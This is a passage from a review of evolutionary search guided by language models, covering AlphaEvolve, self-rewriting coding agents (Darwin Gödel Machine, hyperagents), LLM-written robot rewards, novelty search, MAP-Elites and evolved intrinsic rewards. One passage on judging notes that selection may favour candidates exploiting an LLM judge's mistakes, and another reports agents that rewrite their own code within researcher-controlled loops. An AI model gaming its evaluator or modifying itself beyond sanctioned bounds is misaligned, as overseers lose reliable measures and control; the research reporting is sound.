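The two fractions add up to 2 when $c$ and $m$ are equal, and to more than 2 otherwise, so the formula gives higher scores to machines on which the job would take similar shares of the free processors and free memory. A job that would take half of each scores −3. On a machine with the same free processors but four times as much free memory, the job would take only an eighth of the memory and score about −4.9. The scheduler would choose the first machine and keep the second machine's spare memory for a job that needs it.

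AlphaEvolve tested candidate formulas in a simulator that used records of past workloads. Novikov and colleagues then checked the best formula on recent workloads that the search had not used. In service, the formula recovers an average of 0.7% of Google's computing capacity. The researchers preferred it to a policy trained by deep reinforcement learning because it performed better and engineers could read it.

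### How much of the credit belongs to evolution?

Novikov and colleagues tested whether language models could find such improvements without selection by giving them the same initial program every time instead of the best programs so far. The results were worse on both problems they tried, matrix multiplication and the kissing number, which is how many equal spheres can touch a central one without overlapping. Leaving the background information out of the prompt also made the results worse on both. On matrix multiplication, the results were worse with only a small language model, and when evolution could change only one function. These comparisons average three runs for each setting, so they are better evidence that each part helps than of how much it helps.

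The overall success rate is harder to judge. On more than 50 open mathematical problems, AlphaEvolve matched the best known solution about 75% of the time and beat it about 20% of the time. Davis objected that DeepMind had published only the problems with improvements, and had not disclosed how much computing, human time and trial and error the improvements took.

The list of applications has grown since then. Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (May 2026) reports that the system improved a program that corrects DNA-sequencing errors, cutting errors in detecting genetic variants by 30%. On an electricity-grid planning problem, it raised the share of cases in which a neural network found a workable solution from 14% to over 88%. A logistics company used it to improve its routes by 10.4%, which saves over 15,000 kilometres a year. In July, Google released the system to its cloud customers, who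 supply a starting algorithm and define how to score the candidates (Mitchell, 2026, *Google Cloud makes AlphaEvolve generally available*).

The method also works outside Google. *CodeEvolve* (2025) describes an open-source system that matched or beat AlphaEvolve's published results on five of nine benchmarks.

### Programs that edit themselves

The evolving program can itself be an agent that writes code. The Darwin Gödel Machine, introduced in 2025, is a coding agent that produces altered versions of its own program and tests them on programming tasks. It adds the successful versions to an archive and modifies archived versions to produce later ones. Improvements can compound because an agent that programs better should also be better at modifying its own code.

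That argument fails for other skills, because an agent that gets better at judging scientific papers does not become a better programmer. In 2026, researchers from Meta, the University of British Columbia and other institutions addressed this problem with what they call hyperagents. The Decoder's *Meta's hyperagents improve at tasks and improve at improving* describes each one as a single program in which one part does the task and the other rewrites the whole program, including itself.

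| Task | Score before | Score after |
|---|---:|---:|
| Programming (the Polyglot benchmark) | 0.084 | 0.267 |
| Predicting whether a conference accepted a paper | 0.0 | 0.710 |
| Writing rewards for a four-legged robot | 0.060 | 0.372 |

The programming result only equals that of the original Darwin Gödel Machine, which scored close to zero on the other tasks without manual adjustment. The rise on paper review exaggerates the improvement, because guessing between acceptance and rejection should be right about half the time. An agent that scored zero was probably not giving usable answers. But 0.710 is still better than the 0.630 of an established reviewing agent.

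When the part that does the rewriting could not change, the agents improved little or not at all. Progress stalled just as badly without the archive of earlier versions. The system therefore needed both to improve how it made changes and to keep the archive.

Some of what the hyperagents learned carried over to new tasks. Agents that had evolved on paper review and robot rewards then got 50 rounds to produce a grader for Olympiad mathematics solutions, and they improved its score by 0.630. The initial agents and those from the original Darwin Gödel Machine made no gain. The evolved agents had built themselves tools useful for almost any task, such as a record of which versions had done well and notes on why.

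The researchers still chose the tasks and controlled the outer loop. When they let the system modify the rule for choosing parents, its rules beat random choice but not the hand-designed ones. The survey *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Wu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) concludes that, in limited settings, systems can improve how they improve, but that existing studies do not yet establish that self-improvement reliably accelerates.

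### Writing the missing rewards

Evolution can also supply detailed feedback to a reinforcement learner. A language model writes the code for a step-by-step reward, a robot trains on it, and the code's fitness is the trained robot's overall performance. The landmark example was Eureka, a 2023 system by Yecheng Jason Ma and colleagues. Its language model read the simulator's code and a description of the task, wrote a batch of reward functions, and used the training results to revise the best one.

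Chang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *R2E*, set out the two loops formally. If $\pi_r$ is the policy that a robot learns from reward function $r$, and $J(\pi_r)$ is its performance on the task, the outer loop looks for

$$r^*=\arg\max_r J(\pi_r).$$

The learner receives only $r$, not $J$. For a four-legged robot called Ant, $J$ depends on forward speed, while $r$ might combine points for speed, posture and efficient movement.

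Eureka builds each batch on the best reward from the previous one, so a bad batch can lose earlier progress. R2E keeps the five best rewards found so far. It also gives the language model three instructions: to try something unusual, to repair the best reward cautiously, or to combine two good ones. A run produces 16 rewards in each of five rounds, and every reward requires a full training run. The table gives the robots' scores on four of the six tasks in one set. It also gives the average over all six, scaled so that the sparse reward scores 0 and the human-written one scores 1.

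| Reward used in training | Ant | Allegro hand | Cabinet arm | Shadow hand | Average of six |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Sparse (success only) | 1.0 | 0.1 | 0.00 | 0.1 | 0 |
| Human-written | 6.3 | 11.4 | 0.12 | 6.9 | 1 |
| Eureka | 6.6 | 19.2 | 0.38 | 4.9 | 1.46 |
| R2E | 7.3 | 23.4 | 1.00 | 9.0 | 2.49 |

The averages overstate the advantage over human experts because they depend heavily on the cabinet task, where the human-written reward worked badly. Without that task, R2E's average falls to 1.36 and Eureka's to 1.13. R2E still beats the human-written rewards on all six tasks. Robots trained on the sparse reward learned almost nothing on the hand and cabinet tasks, but evolution found rewards that worked using only one overall score per trained robot.

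The model in R2E evidently made good use of earlier results, so its progress was not only due to more candidates giving more chances of a lucky one. On a task in which two robot hands manipulate a pen, 16 rewards written in a single round led to a success rate of 39%, while 20 rewards spread over five rounds led to 60%. Similarly, 40 rewards over five rounds led to 75%, while 48 over three rounds led to 65%.

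It could even learn from complete failure. On one lifting task, every reward function in the first round produced zero successes, so selection had no basis for preferring one over another. The language model read the failed functions, identified what was missing and wrote one that produced some successes, which later rounds improved. Random mutation could not have used the failures in this way. A language model can therefore sometimes make progress even when all candidates score the same, if it understands the task well enough to guess what might work better.

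### Searching for learning rules

Besides the reward, the inner loop includes a learning rule, the code that turns an agent's experience into changes in its network. Sygkounas, Loutfi and Persson (2026) evolved this rule in *Evolutionary Discovery of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms via Large Language Models*. They banned several standard mechanisms, including learning from the agent's own predictions of later rewards, to see whether the search would find alternatives.

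To score a rule, they used it to train agents on five simulated tasks, with five runs on each. For each task, they averaged the best results from the five runs and rescaled the average to between 0 and 1. The rule's fitness was the mean of the five rescaled averages, and selection used only that number. The language model was also given a summary of how training had gone when it wrote the next variants. One generation took about 30 hours on four graphics processors, so 10 generations took about 12 days.

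The best fitness reached 0.65 to 0.69 when GPT-5.2 wrote the changes and 0.37 to 0.47 when Claude 4.5 Opus did. The quality of the mutations depends on the model, but two runs with each are too few to say much more. The researchers then tuned the best rule from each GPT-5.2 run and tested both on the original five tasks and five new ones. On a new swimming task, one rule scored 248, while the best standard algorithm, PPO, scored 95. On a new walking task, the same rule scored 1,604, while SAC, another standard algorithm, scored 4,595. The extra tuning may have helped the evolved rules in these comparisons.

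Both rules were often unstable, with agents reaching a high score during training and then losing some of it. The fitness function counted only the highest score in each run, so selection could not favour rules that kept their gains. The rules were also new combinations of known mechanisms, as one would expect from a model trained on human work, and the researchers name this as a limitation.

### Goals without an automatic evaluator

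All these systems had an automatic evaluator that was practical to run on every candidate, and partial improvements usually raised the score. Novikov and colleagues call the need for automatic evaluation AlphaEvolve's main limitation, because it rules out problems that require experiments by hand. The later results in genomics and quantum computing suggest that Davis was too pessimistic in 2025 in seeing little reason to expect the system to be useful in science outside mathematics. The system's usefulness seems to depend less on the subject than on whether a computer can measure the error.

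Writing a good evaluator can be hard. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) found that experts using AlphaEvolve spent many months discovering the constraints and scores that would guide it to valid solutions. With evolution, the designer doesn't have to explain how to reach the goal, but someone still has to define the goal precisely enough for a program to score it. Some of the work of reward shaping therefore moves to the fitness function.

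Recorded human judgments can sometimes replace a formula. The paper-review task is easy to score because conferences had already decided which papers to accept. But selection then favours agents that predict the decisions of past reviewers, who may have misjudged the papers. A language model can also act as the judge. AlphaEvolve can use one to grade properties such as a program's simplicity, although its developers did not optimise it for this. The judge's mistakes then become part of the fitness function, and selection may favour candidates that exploit them.

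People can also judge the candidates themselves, and better mutations may help most here because they leave fewer candidates to watch. At one minute each, a million candidates would take almost two years to watch without a break, while the 80 robots from an R2E run would take an hour and 20 minutes. REvolve, an earlier system for evolving rewards, already uses human feedback in this way. A goal such as "walk naturally", which people recognise easily but struggle to put into a formula, could therefore serve as a fitness function.

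This does not help when the result takes years to appear. If a school reform takes ten years to show its effects, five rounds of selection would take fifty years, even if hundreds of schools tried different versions at once. A simulation could shorten the wait, but selection would favour whatever worked in the simulation. A language model can still suggest a sensible reform, but evolution cannot improve on it until the results arrive.

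## Why does evolutionary search get stuck, and does rewarding novelty help?

An evolutionary search can run for thousands of generations without getting closer to its goal, even with an evaluator that scores every candidate at once. This has four common causes, which need different remedies.

### Four ways to get stuck

Flat fitness means that every early candidate gets the same score, as in the needle problem. *Behavioral Foundation Models for Quality Diversity* (Bendib, Perrin-Gilbert and Sigaud, 2026) includes a task in which a simulated robot arm scores only if it succeeds in manipulating a cube. Random changes to a network's weights almost never produce a success. Five methods that searched the weights still scored close to zero after 200,000 trials each.

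With deceptive fitness, the scores do differ, but improving them leads away from the best solution. For example, a two-legged robot scored on distance may do best at first by throwing itself forwards. A robot that wobbles from one leg to the other is closer to walking, but it falls sooner and scores less, so selection produces robots that throw themselves further.

A population can also lose its diversity before it has found anything good, a problem called premature convergence. In *Autonomously Acquiring Robot Manipulation Skills with Language-Driven Quality-Diversity*, Garrabé, Khoramshahi and Doncieux (2026) used a plain genetic algorithm to evolve ways for a robot arm to push a mug across a table. It found about 455 successful movements per run, but they left the mug in only about 9 distinct places. A search that rewarded variety reached about 110 places. The genetic algorithm's movements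 at least worked, but when a population has converged on a poor solution, mutation has hardly any other starting points from which to find a better one.

Finally, noisy scores promote lucky candidates. Suppose 99 robots walk 30 centimetres on average and one walks 40, but luck typically changes each result by 10 centimetres in either direction. The best robot then comes first only about 8% of the time, because the luckiest of the other 99 usually beats it. If the algorithm averages 25 tests for each robot, the best one comes first about 99% of the time, but this takes 25 times as much testing. Averaging doesn't help with deception, because measuring a misleading score more precisely doesn't make it a better guide.

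### A maze that punishes progress

In *Abandoning Objectives*, Lehman and Stanley (2011) built a maze to study deception. A simulated robot has a fixed time to get from the start to the exit. Six sensors measure the distance to the nearest wall in different directions, and four others show the direction of the exit. A neural network turns these readings into steering and speed. The robot's fitness is a constant minus its straight-line distance from the exit when time runs out.

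In the hard version of the maze, dead ends lead towards the exit but stop short of it, while the real route passes through places much farther away. A robot that drives into a dead end therefore scores better than one that has started on the right path. Its descendants inherit this behaviour, so more of the population ends up in the dead end. A robot would have to turn back to escape, but one that gets only partway out scores lower than those that stayed, so selection removes it.

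Lehman and Stanley evolved the networks with NEAT, an algorithm that starts with small networks and gradually adds neurons and connections. With up to 250,000 tests per run, NEAT solved the hard maze in 3 of 40 runs. It solved the maze in 4 runs when they replaced the fitness scores with random numbers, so selecting for closeness to the exit worked no better than selecting at random. A lack of diversity cannot fully explain the failures, because NEAT already protects diversity by making similar networks share their fitness.

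### Rewarding novelty

Lehman and Stanley then removed the goal from the scoring. Their method, novelty search, favours candidates whose behaviour differs from what the search has already produced. They described a robot's behaviour by its final position and gave each robot the score

$$\rho(x)=\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}\operatorname{dist}(x,\mu_i),$$

where $\mu_1,\dots,\mu_k$ are the $k$ most similar behaviours in the current population and in an archive of earlier candidates that were novel in their time. Suppose $k=2$. A robot that ends in the crowded dead end, 1 unit from each of its two nearest neighbours, scores 1. One that ends in an empty corridor, 30 and 34 units from its nearest neighbours, scores 32, even if it is farther from the exit. The next generation then explores from that corridor. The program checks whether a robot has reached the exit only to know when to stop.

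| Maze | Solved with novelty | Solved with closeness to the exit | Solved with random selection |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Medium | 40 of 40 | 40 of 40 | 21 of 40 |
| Hard | 39 of 40 | 3 of 40 | 4 of 40 |
| Hard, with two walls removed | 5 of 100 | 2 of 100 | – |

On the medium maze, where both methods always succeeded, novelty search needed about 18,000 tests on average and fitness about 56,000.

Novelty search also did better with a simulated two-legged robot. Over 50 runs, its robots walked an average of 4.0 metres in 15 seconds, compared with 2.9 for robots selected for distance. The best walked 13.7 metres, compared with 6.8. Once a search has found a few ways to fall over, another fall is rewarded little because it isn't new, and staying upright is one of the few new behaviours left to find.

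These results are less paradoxical than they sound, because the description of behaviour reflected the goal even though the novelty score ignored it. Lehman and Stanley recorded the maze robot's final position because the task was to reach a place, and they tracked the walker's position because the task was to cover ground. Going farther across an open floor is one reliable way to end up somewhere new.

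Novelty search depends heavily on how behaviour is described. When Lehman and Stanley used the fitness value itself as the description, novelty search solved the hard maze in only 11 of 40 runs. All positions at the same distance from the exit counted as the same behaviour, so a robot on the real route could count as familiar because another had reached a dead end at that distance. Making the description coarser did much less harm. When they divided the maze into a 4 × 4 grid, the search took about three times as many tests but still succeeded.

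Kistemaker and Whiteson (2011), in *Critical Factors in the Performance of Novelty Search*, offer an explanation based on when a search can safely treat two genomes as the same. It can do so if their descendants have the same chances of reaching each level of fitness, because exploring both would be a waste, but doing so is risky if one genome has much better prospects. Nobody can calculate these prospects for a real task, but the idea clarifies what the designer has to know. Writing a fitness function that leads all the way to the goal requires knowing how each feature of behaviour contributes, while novelty search only requires knowing which features matter.

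### MAP-Elites

Novelty search does not reward improvements to a behaviour it has already found. Quality diversity methods look for many different behaviours and a good example of each. *Illuminating search spaces by mapping elites* (Mouret and Clune, 2015) describes the best-known of these methods, MAP-Elites, in detail.

To use it on the four-legged walking robot, the engineer keeps distance as the fitness and chooses two dimensions of behaviour, such as the average height of the robot's body and the share of time its front feet touch the ground. Dividing each dimension into ten ranges gives a grid of 100 cells, each able to hold one genome.

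The algorithm tests some random genomes and puts each in the cell that matches its behaviour. If two belong in the same cell, the one that walked farther stays. The algorithm then picks an occupied cell at random, makes a mutated copy of its genome, and tests the copy. The copy's behaviour determines its cell, which may be far from its parent's. The algorithm keeps the copy if that cell is empty or if the copy walked farther than the occupant. It repeats this until it runs out of time, producing a map of the best crawler, the best hopper, the best high-stepping walker and so on. Some cells may stay empty because no robot can move in that way.

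A hopper that covers 60 centimetres never has to compete with a crawler that covers 200. An ordinary genetic algorithm would soon discard the hopper, even if a small change to its leg timing would let it run 500 centimetres and no small change would let the crawler go that far. Candidates like this hopper are stepping stones, which are worth keeping for what they can lead to.

Suppose a crawler needs three changes to become a runner, each change appears in one child in 100, and the first two make the robot slower. A search that keeps only improvements needs a child with all three changes at once, which takes about a million tests. MAP-Elites can keep the slower intermediates if nothing better occupies their cells. With 100 occupied cells to pick parents from, each change takes about 10,000 tests (100 × 100), so the runner takes about 30,000.

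Mouret and Clune cite an experiment in which MAP-Elites found better solutions for each cell than a separate search aimed at that cell alone. *Quality-Diversity Algorithms Can Provably Be Helpful for Optimization* (Qian, Xue and Wang, 2024) proves that MAP-Elites can also be much faster than an algorithm that selects only for fitness. The paper studies two classes of problem, including set cover, where the task is to cover a list of items with the collection of sets that has the lowest total weight. MAP-Elites gets as close to the optimum as any fast algorithm is expected to, in a time that grows only polynomially with the size of the problem. The fitness-only algorithm needs exponential time on some instances.

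The map is also useful after the search. If a robot damages a leg, it can switch to a gait that doesn't rely on that leg, without new training. But MAP-Elites is vulnerable to noisy scores. A child replaces the candidate in a cell only if it scores higher, so one lucky test can keep a mediocre candidate in place for the rest of the run.

### The case against objectives

From such results, Stanley and Lehman draw the much broader conclusion in *Novelty Search and the Problem with Objectives* that the more ambitious an objective is, the less its scores help guide a search towards it. *Abandoning Objectives* ends with the advice that to achieve your highest goals, you must be willing to abandon them. A modest goal is close to what the population can already do, so getting a little nearer is usually progress, but the stepping stones to a distant goal usually don't resemble it. Stanley, Lehman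 and Soros (2017), in *Open-endedness*, give the example of a precursor to wings, which a search for faster walkers would throw away because it doesn't increase walking speed.

Stanley also draws on Picbreeder, a website where visitors bred pictures by repeatedly choosing the ones they liked. One line of choices led to a picture of a skull. When an algorithm selected pictures for their resemblance to that skull, the results were still poor after 30,000 generations. The skull's ancestors did not look like skulls, and visitors had kept them because they were interesting for other reasons.

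Picbreeder's visitors were not trying to make a skull, and if they started again they would probably never produce that one. The example shows that people without a target can find something worth having, but not that they can reach a particular target by ignoring it. Someone with a disease to cure or a robot to build needs to reach a particular target. The maze is better evidence that ignoring a target can help a search reach it, but a small enclosed maze has few places to explore.

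The failure in the maze could also be due to the fitness function used there rather than to objectives in general. If fitness measured the distance to the exit along the corridors instead of through the walls, every improvement would lead the right way. But measuring that distance requires a map of the maze, and someone with a map has already solved the problem. Nobody knows the steps that lead to the goals Stanley and Lehman have in mind, so nobody can measure progress towards them this way.

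AI has recently achieved ambitious goals in mathematics by pursuing fixed objectives. Gangloff (2026), in *What makes a theorem interesting?*, points out that all of AI's contributions to research mathematics, including the disproof of Erdős's unit distance conjecture, came about this way. But the models had learned from centuries of human mathematics, so people had already found many of the stepping stones, often while working on something else.

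Lehman and Stanley warn against concluding that novelty search is better than searching for an objective. They expect novelty to be good at finding rough solutions and fitness at refining them. They report that when Mouret repeated the maze experiment, rewarding novelty alone found solutions fastest, while rewarding both novelty and fitness found more exact ones. AlphaEvolve likewise optimises a fixed score while keeping a varied archive. The evidence favours keeping the objective but not selecting candidates by it alone.

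### When there is too much to explore

Novelty search failed in 95 of 100 runs on the hard maze with two of its walls removed. Robots could now leave the maze for an endless empty area, where moving in a slightly different direction counted as new, so they could be novel without learning anything about getting through a maze. Cuccu and Gomez (2011), in *When Novelty Is Not Enough*, likewise found that selecting for novelty alone had no advantage over selecting for fitness on a task with a much larger space of solutions.

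*Novelty search: a Theoretical Perspective* (2019) suggests why. It argues that, in the long run, novelty search behaves like drawing behaviours uniformly at random. No one can sample behaviours directly, and most random genomes do much the same useless thing, so this is still far better than drawing genomes at random. But the search takes longer as the number of possible behaviours grows. With 50 divisions per dimension, a search can cover the 2,500 cells of a two-dimensional behaviour space, but six dimensions make about 16 billion cells.

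Two findings weaken this objection. When Lehman and Stanley described the maze robot by 200 positions along its path, or 400 numbers, the search did not get significantly worse. Walls and simple networks allow far fewer kinds of path than 400 numbers could describe, so the number of dimensions can be a poor measure of how much there is to explore. *Novelty Search makes Evolvability Inevitable* (2020) also found that the search gets better at exploring over time. Genomes whose offspring behave in many different ways produce more novel offspring, so selection favours them. In the hard maze and on a robot arm, the offspring of populations selected for novelty reached more of the possible outcomes than those of populations selected for fitness or at random.

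A designer can also set a minimum standard. In a variant that Kistemaker and Whiteson describe, candidates that fail it get a novelty score of zero, so the search does not spend time on them. In the open maze, the rule might be to stay inside the maze. Such a rule brings back part of the objective, and the designer has to know what to rule out.

### Learning the dimensions

Novelty search removes the need to design a reward for every step, but someone still has to decide which differences in behaviour count. *Exploring Promising Stepping Stones by Combining Novelty Search with Interactive Evolution* (2012) calls this the most challenging part of novelty search. *Exploring Definitions of Quality and Diversity in Sonic Measurement Spaces* (2025) adds that hand-made dimensions for comparing behaviour take expertise and can miss important relationships, while dimensions learned from labelled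 examples can inherit the labels' biases.

*AutoQD* (Hedayatian and Nikolaidis, 2025) derives the dimensions from what the robots do. It represents each policy by how often it visits each situation and what it does there, then compresses this into the few dimensions along which the better policies differ most. The algorithm recalculates these dimensions as the archive fills up. On six simulated robots, the paper compares AutoQD with a search that used hand-made dimensions, and judges both archives by the hand-made dimensions. AutoQD still had the higher total score on all six robots, and scored about twice as high on the four-legged Ant.

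AutoQD did less well on other measures for two of the robots. On one, it found many different but not very useful ways of sliding slowly forward. On the other, it concentrated on the feet and missed gaits that lift the whole leg. A statistical method finds how behaviour varies without identifying which differences people care about. Hedayatian and Nikolaidis also warn that in very random environments, it may take many trials to establish how a policy behaves.

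The grid doesn't have to be designed by hand either. *Vector Quantized-Elites* (2025) learns how to group behaviours into cells, while *Dominated Novelty Search* (2025) uses no cells. It scores each candidate by how far its behaviour is from that of fitter candidates, and it outperformed existing methods on standard benchmarks, including some with learned or high-dimensional descriptions of behaviour.

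Garrabé and colleagues had the language model GPT-4o choose the dimensions from a plain description of the task. It proposed four moments to look at, such as the first contact with the mug, and four things to measure, such as the gripper's position. Combining them gave 16 descriptions of behaviour, and the algorithm kept a separate grid for each. The table shows the average number of distinct successful behaviours each method found over five runs, counted using hand-written dimensions.

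| Method | Grasp a mug | Open a drawer | Turn on a tap | Push a mug |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Genetic algorithm | 0 | 0.6 | 84.6 | 8.6 |
| MAP-Elites, hand-written dimensions | 5.8 | 113 | 85 | 110 |
| MAP-Elites, one description by GPT-4o | 141 | 97 | 85 | 138 |
| MAP-Elites, 16 descriptions by GPT-4o | 376 | 334 | 85 | 141 |

The hand-written dimensions did badly on grasping because they measured where the gripper first touched the mug, and few early candidates touched it at all. GPT-4o's descriptions also distinguished between candidates that missed, so the search had something to build on. The results varied a lot between runs, and Garrabé and colleagues expect the hand-written dimensions to catch up in longer ones. They had also made the search much easier by limiting each candidate to a starting pose near the object and one straight movement. Still, the model needed no examples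 or expert help with the individual tasks.

Better behaviour dimensions cannot help if mutation hardly ever produces a new behaviour, as in the cube task. Bendib and colleagues addressed this by having MAP-Elites search short codes instead of network weights. They first trained a model on recordings of varied, non-expert behaviour, so that a code of 50 numbers selects one of many coherent ways of moving. Searching these codes worked on the sparse and deceptive tasks where every method that searched weights had failed, including one that started from networks trained on the same recordings. The researchers still specified the behaviour dimensions for each environment.

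### Letting a model judge what is interesting

Picbreeder's visitors could see which pictures were interesting, so they didn't need a list of dimensions. A program that could judge interestingness might do the same for searches too large for people to follow. Mathematics is a good place to test this, because a program can generate endless true statements, but very few are worth having.

*Learning Interestingness in Automated Mathematical Theory Formation* (2025) evolves short programs that score how interesting a mathematical concept is, and uses them to guide a search for new concepts. The best evolved programs beat a random baseline, whereas few of the programs GPT-4o wrote without evolution did. But each program's fitness was the number of known concepts that its search rediscovered. The selection of scoring programs therefore still had an objective, which favoured programs that guided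 the search towards what mathematicians had already found.

Gangloff tested how well a language model's judgment matches that of mathematicians, using pairs of theorems from Mathlib, a large library of computer-checked mathematics. In each pair, contributors had listed only one theorem as a main result. Given only the statements, the model rated the listed theorem higher in 76% of pairs. A formula based on simple features, such as the lengths of the statement and the proof, did so in 78%, and combining the two raised this to 81%. When the model was also given the proofs, it did as well as the formula, and it did better on lists of celebrated theorems because it had information about which results people teach and survey.

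So a model can recognise much of what mathematicians value, which a novelty score cannot do. It is less certain that a model can recognise stepping stones. Gangloff also measured how much later proofs relied on each theorem, and that measure alone identified the main result in only 58% of pairs, not far above chance. The theorems people single out are often not the ones others build on, so a search guided by the model's judgement could still discard some of the stepping stones it needs.

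## Can selection for fitness produce useful intrinsic rewards?

Novelty search selects for new behaviour, but the agents themselves need not be curious. Curiosity could instead be encoded in the genome, as part of an inherited reward function. Selection would then preserve curiosity only where it improved fitness, and nobody would have to decide beforehand what is interesting.

### The best reward for a given learner

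Singh, Lewis and Barto (2009), in *Where Do Rewards Come From?*, turned this idea into an optimisation problem. A year later, Singh, Lewis and colleagues, in *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning*, developed it further. The best reward function is

$$r^*=\arg\max_{r\in\mathcal R}\;\operatorname{E}_{e\sim P}\;\operatorname{E}_{h\sim\langle A(r),e\rangle}\,[F(h)].$$

Here $A$ is the agent with its senses, memory and learning algorithm fixed, but not its reward function. $\mathcal R$ is the set of reward functions it could have, and $A(r)$ is the agent when it learns from the reward function $r$. $P$ is a probability distribution over environments, and $e$ is one environment drawn from it. The history $h$ is everything the agent observes and does in $e$ during its lifetime, and $F(h)$ is the fitness of that lifetime. The two $\operatorname{E}$s average over environments and over the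 chance events within a lifetime, and $\arg\max$ picks the reward function with the highest average fitness.

This has the same form as the outer loop of R2E, in which a language model writes the rewards for a single task. Averaging over many environments also separates what is inherited from what each agent learns. If food is always in boxes but the boxes are in different places in each environment, the inherited reward can favour opening boxes, while each agent learns where they are.

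Suppose fitness is the number of meals an agent eats in its life. One candidate in $\mathcal R$ is the fitness-based reward, which the agent receives only for meals. The best reward in $\mathcal R$ must do at least as well as this one, because $\mathcal R$ includes it. The best reward can do better because real learners have limits. With unlimited time, complete information and an algorithm that always finds the best policy, an agent could learn everything it needed from a reward for eating. But an agent with a short life may die before it finds its first meal, and until then a reward for eating gives it no guidance. A reward for something that usually leads to food can guide it sooner. Singh and colleagues cite the economists Larry Samuelson and Jeroen Swinkels, who argue similarly that an agent that fully understood the world would do best if it wanted only descendants, but one with less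 understanding does better if it also wants food and sex.

This is a bigger change than potential-based shaping, which leaves the best policy the same. An optimal reward may set a different goal because the actual learner achieves higher fitness with it, even though a perfect learner pursuing that goal would lose some fitness. The effect of potential-based shaping is also temporary, because it is equivalent to changing the agent's initial estimates of each action's value, which experience eventually replaces.

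### The boxes experiment

Singh and colleagues tested the framework on a grid of 36 squares, divided into four rooms. Two of the four corners contain a box, and these corners vary between environments. The agent can move, open a box or eat. A closed box always contains food, but the food escapes unless the agent eats it on the step after opening the box. An open box has a 10% chance of closing at each step, with new food inside. The agent's fitness is the number of meals it eats.

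The agent used Q-learning, a standard method that estimates the total future reward of each action in each situation. Its reward could depend on whether it had just eaten and on whether each box was open, closed or just opened, but not on its location. The researchers tried 54,000 such reward functions, a nearly exhaustive search of a coarse grid of values. In one version of the experiment, food was available throughout a life of 10,000 steps. In the other, the agent lived for 20,000 steps and the boxes were empty for the first half.

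| Situation | Best reward, food throughout | Best reward, food in second half only |
|---|---:|---:|
| Just ate, both boxes open | 0.7 | 0.5 |
| Just ate, one box open | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Hungry, one box just opened, the other open | 0.2 | −0.01 |
| Hungry, one box just opened, the other closed | 0.1 | −0.01 |
| Hungry, both boxes open | −0.01 | −0.05 |
| Hungry, one box open, the other closed | −0.05 | −0.05 |
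| Hungry, both boxes closed | −0.02 | −0.05 |

Both reward functions give the highest reward for eating, but they also favour opening a box, which adds nothing to fitness. In the first version, opening a box gives a reward of 0.1 or 0.2. In the second, it gives −0.01, but any other step while hungry gives −0.05, so opening boxes gives the agent the highest reward available when there is no food.

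The second version shows most clearly why this helps. For the first 10,000 steps, an agent with the fitness-based reward gets −0.01 whatever it does, so its reward doesn't favour opening a box over walking into a wall. When food arrives, it still has to learn that boxes matter. By then, the agent with the best reward has spent half its life running between the boxes and opening them, so it starts eating almost at once.

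Running between the boxes also gets an agent more food than waiting beside one, because an open box takes 10 steps to close on average and the walk to the other box usually takes fewer. Agents with the fitness-based reward mostly waited beside one box. Agents with some of the other reward functions kept both boxes open even more often, but they did not take the time to eat after opening a box. They therefore ate less, and selection did not favour their reward functions.

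These comparisons used the best-performing fitness-based reward, which included a small penalty for being hungry. The penalty encourages exploration because the actions an agent has tried soon look worse than those it hasn't. A simpler version, which gave a positive reward for eating and zero otherwise, did much worse. Part of the benefit of a good reward function therefore comes from its effect on the learning algorithm rather than from setting a useful goal.

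The researchers also made the discovery possible by letting the reward depend on the boxes. If the reward could have depended only on hunger, every candidate would have been fitness-based, and selection could not have produced a reward for opening boxes.

### Making up for a poor memory

The 2009 paper contains a similar experiment with food in one corner and water in another. Fitness counted only the steps on which the agent was not hungry, but a thirsty agent could not eat. Every reward function that beat the best fitness-based one included a penalty for thirst. The best penalty was 0.04 per step. The results were sensitive to its size, because agents with too large a penalty drank so much that they ate too little.

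An experiment from 2010 shows more clearly how a reward can compensate for a weakness in the learner. A simulated bird lives among three corridors, one of which has a worm at the far end. When the bird eats the worm, another appears at the end of one of the other two corridors. The bird can't see a worm until reaching it. It plans its route using a model of the world learned from experience, but the model doesn't keep track of which corridors the bird has checked recently, so it keeps predicting worms where the bird has found them before.

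The reward had two parts, one for eating and one for taking an action the bird had not taken recently in the same place. The second part was $1-1/c$, where $c$ is the number of steps since the bird last took that action there. The search selected a weight for each part.

| Reward | Weight on eating | Weight on neglected actions | Worms eaten in 10,000 steps |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Eating only | 1 | 0 | 1.1 |
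| None (random movement) | 0 | 0 | 60.5 |
| Best found | 0.147 | 0.989 | 408.7 |

A bird rewarded only for eating worms got stuck after eating about one, and did far worse than a bird that wandered at random. The best bird was rewarded mainly for doing what it hadn't done recently, so it kept checking all three corridors. A bird that could remember which corridors it had checked since its last meal could eat about 1,150 worms with no reward except for eating. The reward for exploring was therefore a partial substitute for memory. A reward selected for one kind of learner may also be wrong for a better one, which matters if researchers evolve rewards in small agents and then copy them into more capable ones.

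### Intrinsic and extrinsic as two ends of a scale

Psychologists became interested in intrinsic motivation because some behaviour didn't fit the theory that all drives come from bodily needs. Harry Harlow reported in 1950 that monkeys would work for hours on mechanical puzzles with no other reward. Hungry rats sometimes explore an unfamiliar space instead of eating. Singh and colleagues conclude that evolution built in the appeal of exploring, just as it built in the appeal of food. Children explore very soon after birth, before they could have learned that exploring leads to food. The appeal of exploring also lasts, whereas a liking learned through food fades unless food keeps following.

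If so, both kinds of reward have the same origin, and they differ in how directly the rewarded behaviour leads to fitness. In the boxes experiment, eating is close to fitness and opening a box is one step further away. In animals, sex is closer to reproductive success than childhood play is, but neither is the same as leaving descendants. The difference is therefore one of degree, and Singh and colleagues see no hard and fast feature separating the two.

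This is a sensible way to treat borderline cases such as hunger, but it also means that more rewards count as intrinsic. The bird's preference for neglected actions resembles curiosity, while its drive for water is an ordinary appetite, and the framework explains both in the same way. Evidence that selection produces intrinsic rewards in this broad sense does not yet show that it produces anything as flexible as human curiosity.

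### From exhaustive search to evolution

None of these experiments used an evolutionary algorithm. They show which rewards selection should favour, but not that evolution could find those rewards when there are too many candidates to list.

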